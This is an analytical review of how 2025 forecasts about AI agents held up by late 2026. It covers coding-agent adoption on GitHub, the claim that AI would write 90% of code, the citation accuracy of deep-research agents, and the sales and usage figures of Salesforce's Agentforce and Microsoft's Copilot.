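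GitHub gives a better measure than revenue of how widely coding agents are used, because the agents leave traces there. A project may contain a guidance file written for an agent, and its commits may include the agent's name. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects for such traces, using known patterns for more than 50 agents. By 21 February 2026, 12.08% of the projects contained files that pointed to an agent, and 11.51% of the remaining projects had commits that did. Together these give an adoption rate of 22.20%, and a more generous count gives 28.66%.

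Use had grown rapidly since March 2025, so nearly all of this adoption took about a year. New projects were somewhat more likely to use agents, but adoption was otherwise broad and included established organizations. Large, mature projects adopted agents at about the same rate as small ones, which the researchers had not expected. Agent-assisted commits were larger than those people wrote alone, and many added features or fixed bugs. Hobbyists experimenting with agents would probably have produced a different pattern.

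The true figure could be higher, since programmers can tell Claude Code to leave no trace in commits. The estimate also measures the share of projects that used agents, not the share of code agents wrote. A project where an agent fixed a few bugs counts as much as one where agents wrote nearly everything, although a sizeable group of projects did use agents throughout. A rate of 22% to 29% is therefore weak evidence on whether AI was writing 90% of code. It does show that people took up coding agents in 2025, and no other kind of agent left comparable evidence.

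### The models of November 2025

For most of the year, programmers were paying for tools that often went wrong. Willison, who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents because of coding agents, later dated the main change to November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026), a conference talk from September 2026, describes the two models as incremental improvements that happened to cross "an invisible line where something that didn't really work starts working". He said Claude Code and Codex had been error-prone until then, and that the new models made them dependable enough for everyday work.

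The benchmark scores suggest how an incremental improvement could make so much difference. Suppose a programmer gives an agent five bug reports a day, and its chance of fixing each one is independent and equal to its score on SWE-bench Verified. An agent scoring 62.3% would fix all five on about 9% of days, and one scoring 80.9% would do so on about 35%. Real bug reports vary more than this, and the programmer would still have to check the results. But going from about one fully successful day every two weeks to one or two a week can change a person's habits.

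Willison's dating rests on one experienced programmer's judgment. He is enthusiastic about language models but sceptical enough to keep track of what they cannot do. Other programmers' behaviour afterwards gives his dating some support. He recalled that many of them spent the December holidays tinkering with the new combinations of model and agent, and came back in January excited. That month he predicted that during 2026 it would become undeniable that language models write good code, and by September he thought it had.

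If Willison is right about November, coding agents became dependable about five weeks before the end of the year the forecasts had named. This helps explain why people disagreed about the year. Karpathy, for example, complained in October that coding agents had not helped on his project.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. His forecast has three plausible readings.

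| Reading of "90 percent of the code" | True by September 2025? | True by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code written at Anthropic | Probably not | Probably |
| Lines of code written across the industry | No | Very unlikely |
| Code changes completed without human steering | No | No |

Anthropic's own code is the most favorable test of the forecast. AI safety researchers at Redwood Research, who had no stake in the company's sales, examined this case in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It appeared seven months after the forecast, when news articles were reporting that the forecast had come true at Anthropic. The articles drew on a conversation between Amodei and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. Redwood thought they summarized Amodei's remarks reasonably, but did not believe that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code.

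In January 2026, Fortune (2026) judged the forecast "largely true" of Anthropic because Claude had written almost all of Claude Cowork, a new Anthropic product. One new product is weak evidence about a whole company, since new products don't have to fit in with old code. Fortune also misstated the forecast's time frame as six to nine months, which moved the final deadline from September to December 2025, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Amodei's forecast probably came true at Anthropic a few months after the correct deadline.

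Outsiders still have trouble checking such claims. METR, a research organization that tests advanced AI systems, gained unusual access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

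Across the industry, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was wrong by a wide margin. Four months after the latest date he gave, Fortune put AI's share at about 20% to 40% of code in most other businesses. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and later 75%, with human developers reviewing it. Google is one of the largest and keenest users of AI and had reached only half by the deadline, so the industry as a whole cannot have been near 90%.

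The share of lines written by AI is a poor guide to how much of programmers' work it has taken over, even when a company reports the share honestly. Suppose a programmer writes 1,000 lines a month. If an agent takes over 900 of them, AI writes 90% of the code and the programmer types a tenth as much as before. AI also writes 90% if the programmer still writes all 1,000 lines and an agent adds 9,000 lines of tests, scripts and experiments, but in that case the agent has taken over none of the programmer's lines. Because agents produce code cheaply, the share can rise a long way through additions that no one would have paid a person to write. The share also doesn't measure whether programmers got more done, and some results from controlled trials in 2025 were discouraging on that point.

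In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei looked back over three years and said AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a forecast about a decade, but too wide for one with a three-month window.

### Changes that nobody steered

Agents' share of coding work looks much smaller when measured by finished changes than by lines of code. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of the code its working systems run on, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Agents therefore completed only about 12% of changes alone, even at a leading AI developer and almost a year after the release of the models that Willison praised.

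The two figures are consistent. In the calendar example, the agent might write every line of the repair, but only after a programmer has stopped it and told it to keep each event's own time zone. The change would count as entirely AI's work by lines, and it would also be among DeepMind's 88%.

Google has also reported on an agent that worked unsupervised for eleven hours. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how the company's newest model worked on its kit for building agents, which had nearly 800 source files and almost 17,000 tests. The task was to find and fix causes of slowness that involved several files at once. This is harder than most SWE-bench Verified tasks because the cause may be far from the symptom. The next morning, engineers reviewed six proposed improvements, accepting two and rejecting four. The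 accepted changes cut the preparation time for long sessions by about 40% and made the kit load 21% faster.

An agent that finds two such improvements overnight is plainly useful, and no product on sale in January 2025 could do this reliably. But people had to write the instructions beforehand and know which four of the six changes to reject, and the result would have been much worse if Google had merged them all. The example also comes from a product launch, and companies pick good examples for launches.

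OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how much coding agents were speeding up the company's research and found a similar unevenness. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours with no human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks of training runs, but failed 75% of the time on complex coding tasks in inference, the running of models after training. A manager could leave an agent alone with some of this work but not all of it, which an overall average would hide.

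These results contradict the popular version of Amodei's forecast, which assumed that AI writing 90% of the code would be doing 90% of a programmer's work. They are compatible with what Amodei himself said, which was that programmers would still specify and design the software.

Zuckerberg's forecast is harder to excuse on these grounds, because an engineer does more than write code. By the end of 2025, agents could do many of the coding tasks that a company gives a mid-level engineer, but they needed more direction than such a person would. Human engineers also have their work reviewed, and a senior colleague often steers it, so even a good human team would need help with some changes. Still, few managers would call an engineer mid-level who needed help with seven changes out of eight. Judged by the wording he used with Rogan, Zuckerberg's forecast was early, and agents still did not fully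 meet it in late 2026.

He was right about the expense, at least for heavy users. Udinmwen reported that top researchers were running up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day for their coding agents. The timing of the forecast that AI would write most of Meta's code between April and October 2026 seems realistic for a company of that kind, since Google's figures show that AI was already writing half of its new code a year earlier.

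The version of the forecast that Zuckerberg gave investors attracted the least attention but has held up best. He said that it would become possible in 2025 to build a coding agent "around a good mid-level engineer" in ability, but that it would not be extremely widely deployed that year and the dramatic change would come in 2026. Whether the first part came true is still debatable, because there is no agreed test for that level of ability. His timing was nearly exact. The dependable models came in November 2025, agents had reached between a fifth and a third of the GitHub projects in the sample by February, and programmers reorganized their work around agents over the following months.

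## Research agents that search the web and write reports

Research agents were the other kind of agent that found regular users in 2025. They spend minutes searching many sources, then write a report with citations. OpenAI released its version, Deep Research, on 2 February, ten days after Operator. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) promised reports "at the level of a research analyst" in tens of minutes, where a person would need many hours. Altman called it "experts on demand" in a post quoted by TelecomTalk, and said it could do tasks that take hours or days.

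Friar's "not vapor ware" was true of Deep Research, which was useful from the start. It is less clear whether Deep Research worked at the level of an analyst.

### From a question to a cited report

Suppose the manager of a bus company in a cold city asks how much range electric buses lose in winter. The model first writes a plan, which might divide the question into trial results, the effect of heating, and what other operators have done. The harness runs a search and returns a list of pages, including a news article reporting that buses in a trial lost 40% of their range. The article names the trial, so the model searches for the original study and opens it. The study shows that the 40% loss occurred only in the coldest week, and that the average over the winter was 25%. The model records 25% instead of 40%, with a link to the study, and moves on to heating.

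OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train Deep Research on difficult browsing tasks, which taught it to plan, follow leads and backtrack. Chen, Faria and colleagues report in *DR Tulu 2* that a research agent often makes hundreds of searches in one attempt at a question during training. Deep Research took 5 to 30 minutes to produce a report, and the user could do something else in the meantime. It was already on sale in April, when the *AI 2027* scenario predicted that research agents would spend half an hour searching the internet for an answer.

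Some systems divide the work among several models. The one examined in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) has a planner, several researchers that each produce a one-page note, and a writer that turns the notes into a report. Details can get lost at each handover. If a researcher shortens its note on the bus trial to "range loss of up to 40%", the writer may state that buses lose 40% of their range in winter and cite the study. The link then leads to a respectable source that does not support the claim.

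### Launch results, rivals and users

At launch, Deep Research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, had scored 9.1%. The comparison is uneven because Deep Research could browse the web and run code. On GAIA, a set of practical questions that require browsing and other tools, Deep Research averaged 67.4%, against a previous best of 63.6%. OpenAI found that GAIA's answers had leaked onto the web, so it blocked several sites during the test.

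OpenAI also tested the agent on its own set of expert tasks, and domain experts judged that it had saved them hours of difficult work. Its success rate was more closely related to a task's estimated economic value than to the hours a person would need. Tasks that take people a long time, such as reading fifty websites, may therefore be easy for an agent, but it may struggle with quick judgments such as which website to trust. OpenAI warned at launch that Deep Research could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, sometimes made up facts, and often failed to convey how uncertain its claims were.

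Competitors had similar products within months. *BrowseMaster* (2025) introduced another web-searching agent and compared it with research agents from OpenAI, Google, xAI, ByteDance and the Chinese search company Metaso. Perplexity, Microsoft and You.com also offered research modes.

The public evidence of how much people used these products is mostly indirect. OpenAI first allowed Pro subscribers 100 reports a month. By late April the limit was 250 for Pro subscribers, 25 for subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan and 5 for free users, with a less expensive model producing some of the reports. These limits don't measure use, and OpenAI may have raised them because its costs fell as well as because people wanted more. OpenAI's remark in July that many Operator requests were better suited to Deep Research is better evidence of demand. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity also all still had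 a research mode in October 2026, when TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) compared them, whereas OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent. This suggests a steady audience, but it is weaker evidence than the revenue and GitHub traces that coding agents left.

### How often the citations failed

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the research and search modes of several public products in August 2025. Of the 303 questions asked, 168 were leading questions on disputed subjects, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The researchers split each answer into statements and collected the text of the sources it listed. They had a language model, by default GPT-5, judge whether each source supported each statement.

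| Research mode | Relevant statements that no listed source supported | Citations that supported the statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 40.3% or 50.3% (the paper gives both) |
| You.com | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

OpenAI's product was clearly the best, and the longer research seems to have helped. When GPT-5 used ordinary web search, 58.9% of its relevant statements had no support. But Deep Research's reports averaged 142 statements and about 200 citations. At the rates in the table, a typical report contained about 15 relevant statements that none of its sources supported, and about 40 citations that did not support the statement they were attached to.

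An unsupported statement may still be true. The researchers could not read about 15% of the linked pages, often because of a paywall, and excluded them, so some well-founded statements probably counted as unsupported. On a sample of 100 judgments, GPT-5's verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human checkers, and using it to grade a GPT-5 product could have favoured OpenAI. The worst figures are also hard to believe. The study rated 58% of Perplexity's citations accurate, which implies that a fair number of its statements had support, yet it found support for almost none of the relevant ones. The table is good evidence that citations often failed, but its figures for the weakest products are unreliable.

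Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether the cited pages existed. They tested the links in reports that OpenAI's and Google's 2025 agents had produced for 100 research questions in Chinese and English. When a link was dead, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. If there was none, they counted the address as invented.

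By this measure, OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links and Google's invented 13.3%. That is between one and two per report for OpenAI and about 15 for Google, whose agent cited far more pages. In total, 10.1% of OpenAI's links and 18.5% of Google's were dead, including links to pages that had once existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few of the links counted as invented may have pointed to real pages.

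Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave a link-testing tool to three ordinary chatbot models with web search, and the share of dead links in the models' final answers fell below 1%. Such a tool would not catch the mistake in the bus report, where the link works but the sentence is wrong.

Neither study ran the same checks on reports by human analysts. People also cite sources carelessly, so these numbers don't measure how far Deep Research fell short of the analyst OpenAI compared it to in its announcement.

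### Why people put up with the errors

An error in a Deep Research report did no harm until somebody relied on it, whereas Operator could order the wrong groceries. Readers of a report had a chance to catch errors first, and they could choose which sentences were worth checking.

Suppose the bus manager would need six hours to research the question alone. Reading the agent's report takes half an hour, and checking the three figures that matter most to the purchase takes another half hour, so the manager saves five hours even if a tenth of the remaining statements are wrong. The saving is much smaller if every statement matters, as it might in evidence to a court. The average GPT-5 report in the *DeepTRACE* study had about 124 relevant statements, and checking them at two minutes each would take more than four hours. Research agents were therefore most useful to people who wanted an overview,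 a reading list or a few facts they could confirm themselves.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that as agents make drafts easy to produce, the bottleneck becomes checking whether they can be trusted. Checking is harder when the reader cannot see how the agent reached its conclusions. *Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks for the main complaints about a company's products and receives a polished paragraph reporting only minor ones. The analyst cannot tell whether the agent left out an important source of complaints.

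Omissions like this are the main weakness in the case for imperfect drafts, because a reader can check every citation in a report and still be misinformed by what it leaves out. In the *DeepTRACE* study, GPT-5 Deep Research gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the questions on disputed subjects, meaning that the answers did not include points on both sides. The other research modes gave one-sided answers more often.

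### Searching in 2026

Agents have since become much better at finding things. The usual test is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. People wrote the questions and confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of Deep Research could not answer them, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro could answer 77.9% correctly, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports 91.5% for that model and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Teams of agents can score slightly higher, and Steel.dev lists 93.3% for one running on Claude Mythos 5.

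The companies measured most of these scores themselves, but OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, got similar results in an August test. Claude Opus 5, using Perplexity's search engine, scored 89.0%, with a margin of error of two or three points. Even AREX-2, a small model that anyone can download, reached 84.0% in September, well above GPT-5.2 Pro's score nine months earlier. On Humanity's Last Exam, where Deep Research had made news with 26.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% using tools.

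BrowseComp rewards an agent for finding one correct answer. Writing a report also involves deciding which of many findings matter and attaching each to the right source, and progress on this is harder to see. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) compared individual claims in agents' reports with the evidence the agents had retrieved. It found that strong systems could leave out key evidence and credit claims to the wrong sources without losing marks for overall quality. A reader judging the reports by general impression would probably miss these faults too.

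Wu then replaced only the part that writes the report. The replacement extracts facts from the sources, arranges them in an outline, and drafts each section from claims still linked to their sources. In three existing research systems, this cut made-up content by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 and included more of the necessary facts. Because the searching had not changed, much of the trouble must have arisen in the writing, after the agent had found the right pages. A large share of the errors can therefore be removed without a better model.

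### An analyst's task without the analyst's job

In 2025 Deep Research could work alone for half an hour and return a report worth reading, which is more than Operator could usually do. Altman's June claim that agents capable of "real cognitive work" had arrived fairly described Deep Research, but his January phrase about agents joining the workforce did not, because an analyst's job includes much more than writing reports.

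A human analyst at the bus company would know why the manager was asking, remember that one supplier exaggerated its figures last year, call another bus company, and revise the advice when prices changed. Deep Research began each report with only a prompt and any files the user attached. It did not continue working on the project afterwards or detect when a finding went out of date. At launch it could not access a company's subscriptions or internal records, and the user had to act on its findings. OpenAI hoped that Operator would eventually do this.

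OpenAI has since removed some of these limits. From February 2026 users could connect Deep Research to other apps, restrict its searches to sites they trusted, and interrupt it with new instructions. GPT-6 Astra can research a subject online and draft a summary in the user's email, and when a long coding job outgrows the amount of text it can handle at once, it can keep notes. These are parts of what an employee does, and buyers of a "virtual collaborator" would want all of them. But when Epoch AI tried six models on its own real work tasks in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

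## Salesforce, Microsoft and the promise of digital labor

Salesforce, the largest seller of customer-management software, marketed agents to businesses as digital workers. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, set one of the few numerical targets of the period, a billion agents by the end of 2025. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, forecast that agents would absorb the software that businesses run on. Benioff missed his target by too much for timing to explain, and Nadella's forecast had only partly come true by December 2026.

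### What Benioff and Nadella forecast

Salesforce introduced Agentforce, its platform for building agents, in September 2024. Salesforce's *Dreamforce 2024*, a summary of that month's conference, quotes Benioff's vision "to empower one billion agents with Agentforce by the end of 2025". The number and date are clear, though "empower" is vague. In mid-2025, Benioff was still aiming for a billion active agents, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Says AI Handles Up to Half Its Workload*.

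UNLEASH (2024), a news site for HR managers, noted in December 2024 that Benioff had adopted the phrase "digital labor" since September. At a launch that month, Cloud Wars reported, he said the market for digital labor was "not just in the billions but in the trillions", and he counted the driverless taxi he had taken that morning as part of it. The American Bazaar quoted a range of "three to twelve trillion dollars", and in March 2025 the company published *The Key to Tapping a $6T Digital Labor Opportunity* (2025). None of these sums came with a date, and it is hard to hold anyone to an estimate that includes robots and varies by a factor of four. The sums are closer to what employers spend on wages than to what they spend on software, and far larger than Salesforce's revenue of $37.9 billion in the year to January 2025.

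Nadella made his forecast on a podcast in December 2024. Windows Central quotes him as saying "the notion that business applications exist, that's probably where they'll all collapse" in the agent era. He described them as databases with "a bunch of business logic" on top, meaning the rules for who may change a record and what happens next. Agents would take over these rules and work across many databases at once, so nobody would need a separate program for each. He later repeated the idea, according to Forward Future. He gave no date either time, so it was not a forecast for 2025, although people often discussed it alongside forecasts that were.

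### How an enterprise agent platform works

A customer writes to a furniture shop's website that a lamp has arrived broken and asks for a refund. The platform identifies the customer and sends the model the message and a short list of actions the shop allows, such as looking up an order, offering a replacement or issuing a refund. The model requests the order record, which shows that the lamp cost $80 and arrived last week, and then requests a refund. An ordinary program checks that request against fixed rules, which might allow refunds only within 30 days, up to $200 and to the original card. The request passes, and the model writes the customer a reply. If the customer had asked for a refund on a $900 sofa, the program would have blocked the refund and the platform would have passed the conversation to an employee.

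Permissions also limit the agent. Like a support clerk's login, the agent's access does not extend to the payroll or another customer's file. When Salesforce connected its software to ChatGPT in December 2026, its marketing chief, Desiree Motamedi, said that the permissions, workflows and controls companies had already set up would "carry through" (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

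Little of this resembles hiring someone. A clerk who handled twelve broken lamps in a week would suspect the packaging and call the warehouse, but the agent handles the thirteenth lamp exactly like the first unless somebody changes its instructions. These limits are sensible because they let a shop use a model that is sometimes wrong without risking much money. But the shop has bought an automated procedure that understands ordinary language, and still needs people to design it, maintain its rules and take the hard cases.

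### Agentforce in Salesforce's results

Salesforce's quarterly results show how much businesses paid for Agentforce. The last column compares Agentforce's annualized revenue with four times Salesforce's total revenue for the quarter.

| Results published | Deals since launch | Paid deals | Agentforce annualized revenue | Share of company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 5,000 | Over 3,000 | Not given | – |
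| September 2025 | Over 12,500 | Nearly half | Not given | – |
| December 2025 | Over 18,500 | Over 9,500 | About $540 million | 1.3% |
| February 2026 | Over 29,000 | Not given | $800 million | 1.8% |
| May 2026 | Not given | Not given | $1.2 billion | 2.7% |
| August 2026 | Not given | Not given | Over $1.5 billion (wider definition) | 3.3% |
| December 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | – |

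In February 2025, Salesforce announced that no company was better placed to lead customers "through the digital labor revolution". About three in five Agentforce deals were paid at the time. By September, the share had fallen to nearly half, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce Q2 solid, outlook light with expansion into ITSM on deck*. An unpaid deal may be little more than a free trial, so the number of paid deals is the better measure of demand.

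Demand grew quickly. Salesforce reported in December 2025 that paid deals had risen 50% in three months and that Agentforce's annualized revenue was up 330% in a year. Alpha Spread puts that revenue at $540 million, or about $57,000 a year per paid deal, which is roughly what it costs to employ one customer service worker in the United States. The typical buyer at the end of 2025 was therefore running a pilot-sized deployment, though a few large clients could have been spending far more than the average.

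After that, Salesforce changed which Agentforce figures it published almost every quarter. In February 2026 it reported a total of 29,000 deals without saying how many were paid, and introduced a new measure, the "Agentic Work Unit", for tasks that agents complete. In May it did not report the number of deals. In August it widened the definition of Agentforce revenue to include other AI products, including the assistant in its messaging program Slack, so part of the rise from $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion may come from relabelling. Salesforce left Agentforce revenue out of its December 2026 results. Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, pointed out that the figure had still been rising when the company stopped reporting it.

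Salesforce now builds agents into all its programs, which makes a separate figure for Agentforce revenue harder to define. This may be why it stopped reporting one. During 2026 it also put its older sales and service programs into a revenue category called "Agentforce Apps", which makes it even harder to see what the agents earn. But companies do not usually stop publishing a number that makes them look good. In *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue. Here's What It Means for Shareholders*, Jadeja (2026) raised the possibility that the change hides a slowdown, while still rating the shares a buy.

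Agents have not visibly made Salesforce grow faster. Its revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was up 13%, but Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) notes that $470 million of it came from Informatica, a data company Salesforce had bought. Excluding Informatica, revenue grew between 8% and 9%, about the same as a year earlier.

Pricing has also moved away from the idea of labor. Agentforce initially cost $2 per conversation, according to *The Copilot Is Dead* (2025), so a client paid for a piece of work. In May 2025 Salesforce added a price of ten cents per action, which made looking up an order much cheaper than settling a long dispute. CRN's *Salesforce’s Dreamforce 2025* (2025) reported "more ways to pay" that October. In August 2026, Futurum's *Salesforce Q2 FY 2027* listed subscriptions, consumption, agents and outcomes as ways for the company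 to charge for AI.

Premium editions of Salesforce's sales and service programs, with agents included, were among its faster-growing products in 2026. Clients buy a seat for each employee who uses the programs. Benioff called seats "durable" in December 2026, as Wheatley reported. He may be right, but if agents were replacing his clients' staff on a large scale, he should expect to sell fewer seats.

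### Salesforce's own support staff

Salesforce offered itself as the best example of digital labor. Benioff said on a podcast, reported by CNBC in September 2025, that he had reduced the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. The company told CNBC that agents had cut the number of cases its staff handled, so it had stopped filling vacant support posts and moved hundreds of people to other work, such as sales. The reduction of about 4,000 therefore did not come entirely from dismissals. Six weeks later Salesforce launched a new version of Agentforce with the message that AI "doesn’t replace people, it elevates them", which is hard to reconcile with Benioff's account.

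The February 2025 results include some evidence for what he said. On Salesforce's help website, Agentforce had handled 380,000 conversations, resolved 84% of them and passed 2% to staff. The other 14%, about 53,000 conversations, were neither resolved nor passed on. Some of those customers presumably gave up, and others may have phoned later. Salesforce had advantages that few of its clients share. The questions were about its own products, it had written the manuals, and its engineers had built the agent.

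Even so, this is the strongest case either company produced in 2025 of agents replacing office staff. A reduction of 4,000 jobs is too large to be just a demonstration, though a cost-conscious company might have cut some of them anyway.

Benioff's broader claim in mid-2025 that AI was doing 30% to 50% of Salesforce's work is much weaker. He did not say whether he was counting hours, tasks or lines of code. Particle.news reported that the company had cut more than 1,000 jobs that year and planned to hire 1,000 people to sell its agents.

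### CRMArena-Pro

Salesforce's researchers were more cautious about agents than its chief executive. In May 2025, Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research published *CRMArena-Pro*, a benchmark that tests agents on office work in a simulated company that uses Salesforce. The records are invented but realistic, and the 19 kinds of task come from sales, customer service and preparing price quotes. An agent might have to find out which salesperson closes deals fastest, or whether a quote breaks company policy.

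The tasks came in two versions. In the single-turn version, the agent receives everything it needs in one request. In the multi-turn version, a second model plays a user who reveals details gradually, so the agent has to ask for what is missing. The best agents succeeded about 58% of the time in the single-turn version and about 35% in the multi-turn version. They did best at following a set workflow, where the top agents succeeded more than 83% of the time in the single-turn version. Agents almost never protected confidential information unless their instructions mentioned confidentiality, and adding such instructions made them worse at the tasks.

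The 35% here is compatible with the 84% on the help website because many help questions have an answer in the manual, whereas the benchmark's tasks require the agent to combine records and reach a specific result. Each benchmark task also has a known right answer, while a help conversation can count as resolved when the customer stops writing.

These scores explain much of the platform's design. A business cannot let an agent work unsupervised on tasks it gets wrong two times in three, but it can use one for a narrow procedure with fixed rules and have a person handle the rest. The models date from early 2025, and today's would very probably score much higher. But when Benioff was promising a billion agents, these scores were his own company's evidence of what agents could do.

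### Microsoft's agents and its sales targets

Microsoft could reach many customers more easily, since most big companies already used its software. Copilot, its AI assistant, works inside programs such as Word and Excel, and customers can build their own agents with Copilot Studio. Microsoft said in May 2025 that more than 230,000 organizations had used Copilot Studio, and Nadella told investors in July that customers had created three million agents in a year. An employee can make one in a few minutes by pointing it at a folder of documents, so many of the three million may have answered a few questions and never been used again.

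In December 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft had lowered growth targets for some of its AI sales staff, suggesting that agents were hard to sell. Salespeople in one American unit had been asked to raise customers' spending on Foundry, a Microsoft platform for building AI applications and agents, by 50%. Fewer than a fifth of them did, and Microsoft reportedly cut the goal to about 25% for the following year. Microsoft replied that it had not lowered its aggregate sales quotas for AI products, and that the report confused growth with quotas.

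Both accounts can be true, because a growth target can fall while the quota stays the same. If a unit sells $100 million of software one year and has a growth target of 50%, its quota for the next year is $150 million. If it then sells only $120 million, a growth target of 25% again gives a quota of $150 million. Microsoft's denial therefore does not contradict the more interesting part of the report, that most salespeople in the Microsoft unit had missed their goal.

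Sales of Copilot itself have gone better. Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats in January 2026, and Jadeja put the number at over 30 million that December. Copilot is an add-on to Microsoft 365, which had about 450 million business seats in January, so roughly one in fifteen now has Copilot. But a seat is a license for one person, and the number of seats doesn't measure how often people use Copilot or whether they have ever given a task to an agent.

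The collapse of business applications that Nadella forecast has not happened. Benioff said in August 2026 that agents' calls to Salesforce's programs had risen sixfold and that "usage is exploding" (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*). Benioff has an interest in saying so, but the company's record revenue supports him. Nadella was more accurate about the screens people look at, since a salesperson can now update Salesforce's records by talking to ChatGPT, without opening Salesforce.

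The business logic has mostly stayed in the applications, although Nadella expected agents to take it over. One reason is that a program applies a rule every time, while a model may overlook one in its instructions, such as the furniture shop's refund limit, particularly if a customer argues well. Better models make such lapses less likely, but auditors and managers also want rules they can read.

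### Agents created, agents in use and work completed

Whether digital labor arrived in 2025 depends heavily on what one counts.

| Count | Evidence from around the end of 2025 | Verdict on digital labor |
|---|---|---|
| Agents created | Microsoft's customers made three million in a year | It arrived in large numbers |
| Agents in use | Salesforce had 9,500 paid deals | It was growing fast from a small base |
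| Work completed | Salesforce's agents had completed 2.4 billion "work units" by January 2026, and its support staff had shrunk by 4,000 | It did some customer service and little else that outsiders could check |

Even on the most generous count, Salesforce fell far short of Benioff's billion agents. Each of its 18,500 deals, paid or not, would have had to produce about 54,000 agents to reach that number. A billion agents would have completed an average of between two and three work units each since the launch.

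Figures on the use of agents are scarcer than figures on their creation. Salesforce reported in December 2025 that the number of Agentforce accounts "in production", meaning beyond the trial stage, had grown 70% in a quarter, but it did not say how many there were.

Work units are small, though they sound closer to what a buyer wants. Agentforce's annualized revenue in August 2026 works out to about $375 million a quarter. Agentforce and Slack agents completed 3.2 billion units that quarter, so revenue was about 12 cents a unit. A unit is therefore probably closer to one lookup than to one settled complaint. The definition can also change. In December, Salesforce compared its latest 7.2 billion units with a restated 4 billion for an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Faisal identifies that period as the previous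 quarter, for which the company had originally reported 3.2 billion.

Salesforce has meanwhile spent heavily on companies whose agents answer customers' questions. In June 2026 it agreed to buy Fin, formerly Intercom, for about $3.6 billion, more than twice Agentforce's annualized revenue. Wheatley also reported a $2.7 billion deal to buy Cresta, a customer service automation firm. Fin had been charging clients about a dollar for each query its agent resolved. Charges per resolved query are a closer measure of finished work than any figure Benioff gave in 2025, although a query can be counted as resolved when the customer has given up.

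## Forecasts of business adoption, and what surveys and company data showed

Salesforce and Microsoft counted their own customers, so their figures cannot show how many businesses in general adopted agents. Deloitte, a consultancy, predicted how many companies would deploy agents in 2025. Gartner, which advises companies on buying technology, predicted how many agent projects would be canceled. Surveys can test Deloitte's forecast and give early evidence on Gartner's. They can also test the most important part of Altman's January 2025 forecast, that agents might change what companies produce.

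### What Deloitte and Gartner predicted

In its technology predictions for 2025, published on 19 November 2024, Deloitte (2024) expected 25% of enterprises using generative AI to "deploy" agents by 2025, and 50% by 2027. TrendWatching's *2025 by the numbers* gave a weaker version of the same forecast, in which 25% of American companies using generative AI would launch "pilots or proofs of concept". A two-week trial by three employees would count as a pilot but hardly as a deployment.

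In June 2025, Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear business value, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2025). Gartner also warned that the "agent washing" Sapphire Ventures had predicted was under way, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did. This makes surveys harder to interpret, since a manager who reports using agents may have bought a chatbot relabeled as an agent.

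Gartner polled 3,412 webinar attendees, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner* (2025). Of these, 19% said their organization had invested significantly in agents and 42% said it had invested conservatively. People who attend a webinar on a technology are more interested in it than most, so these shares are probably higher than among businesses in general.

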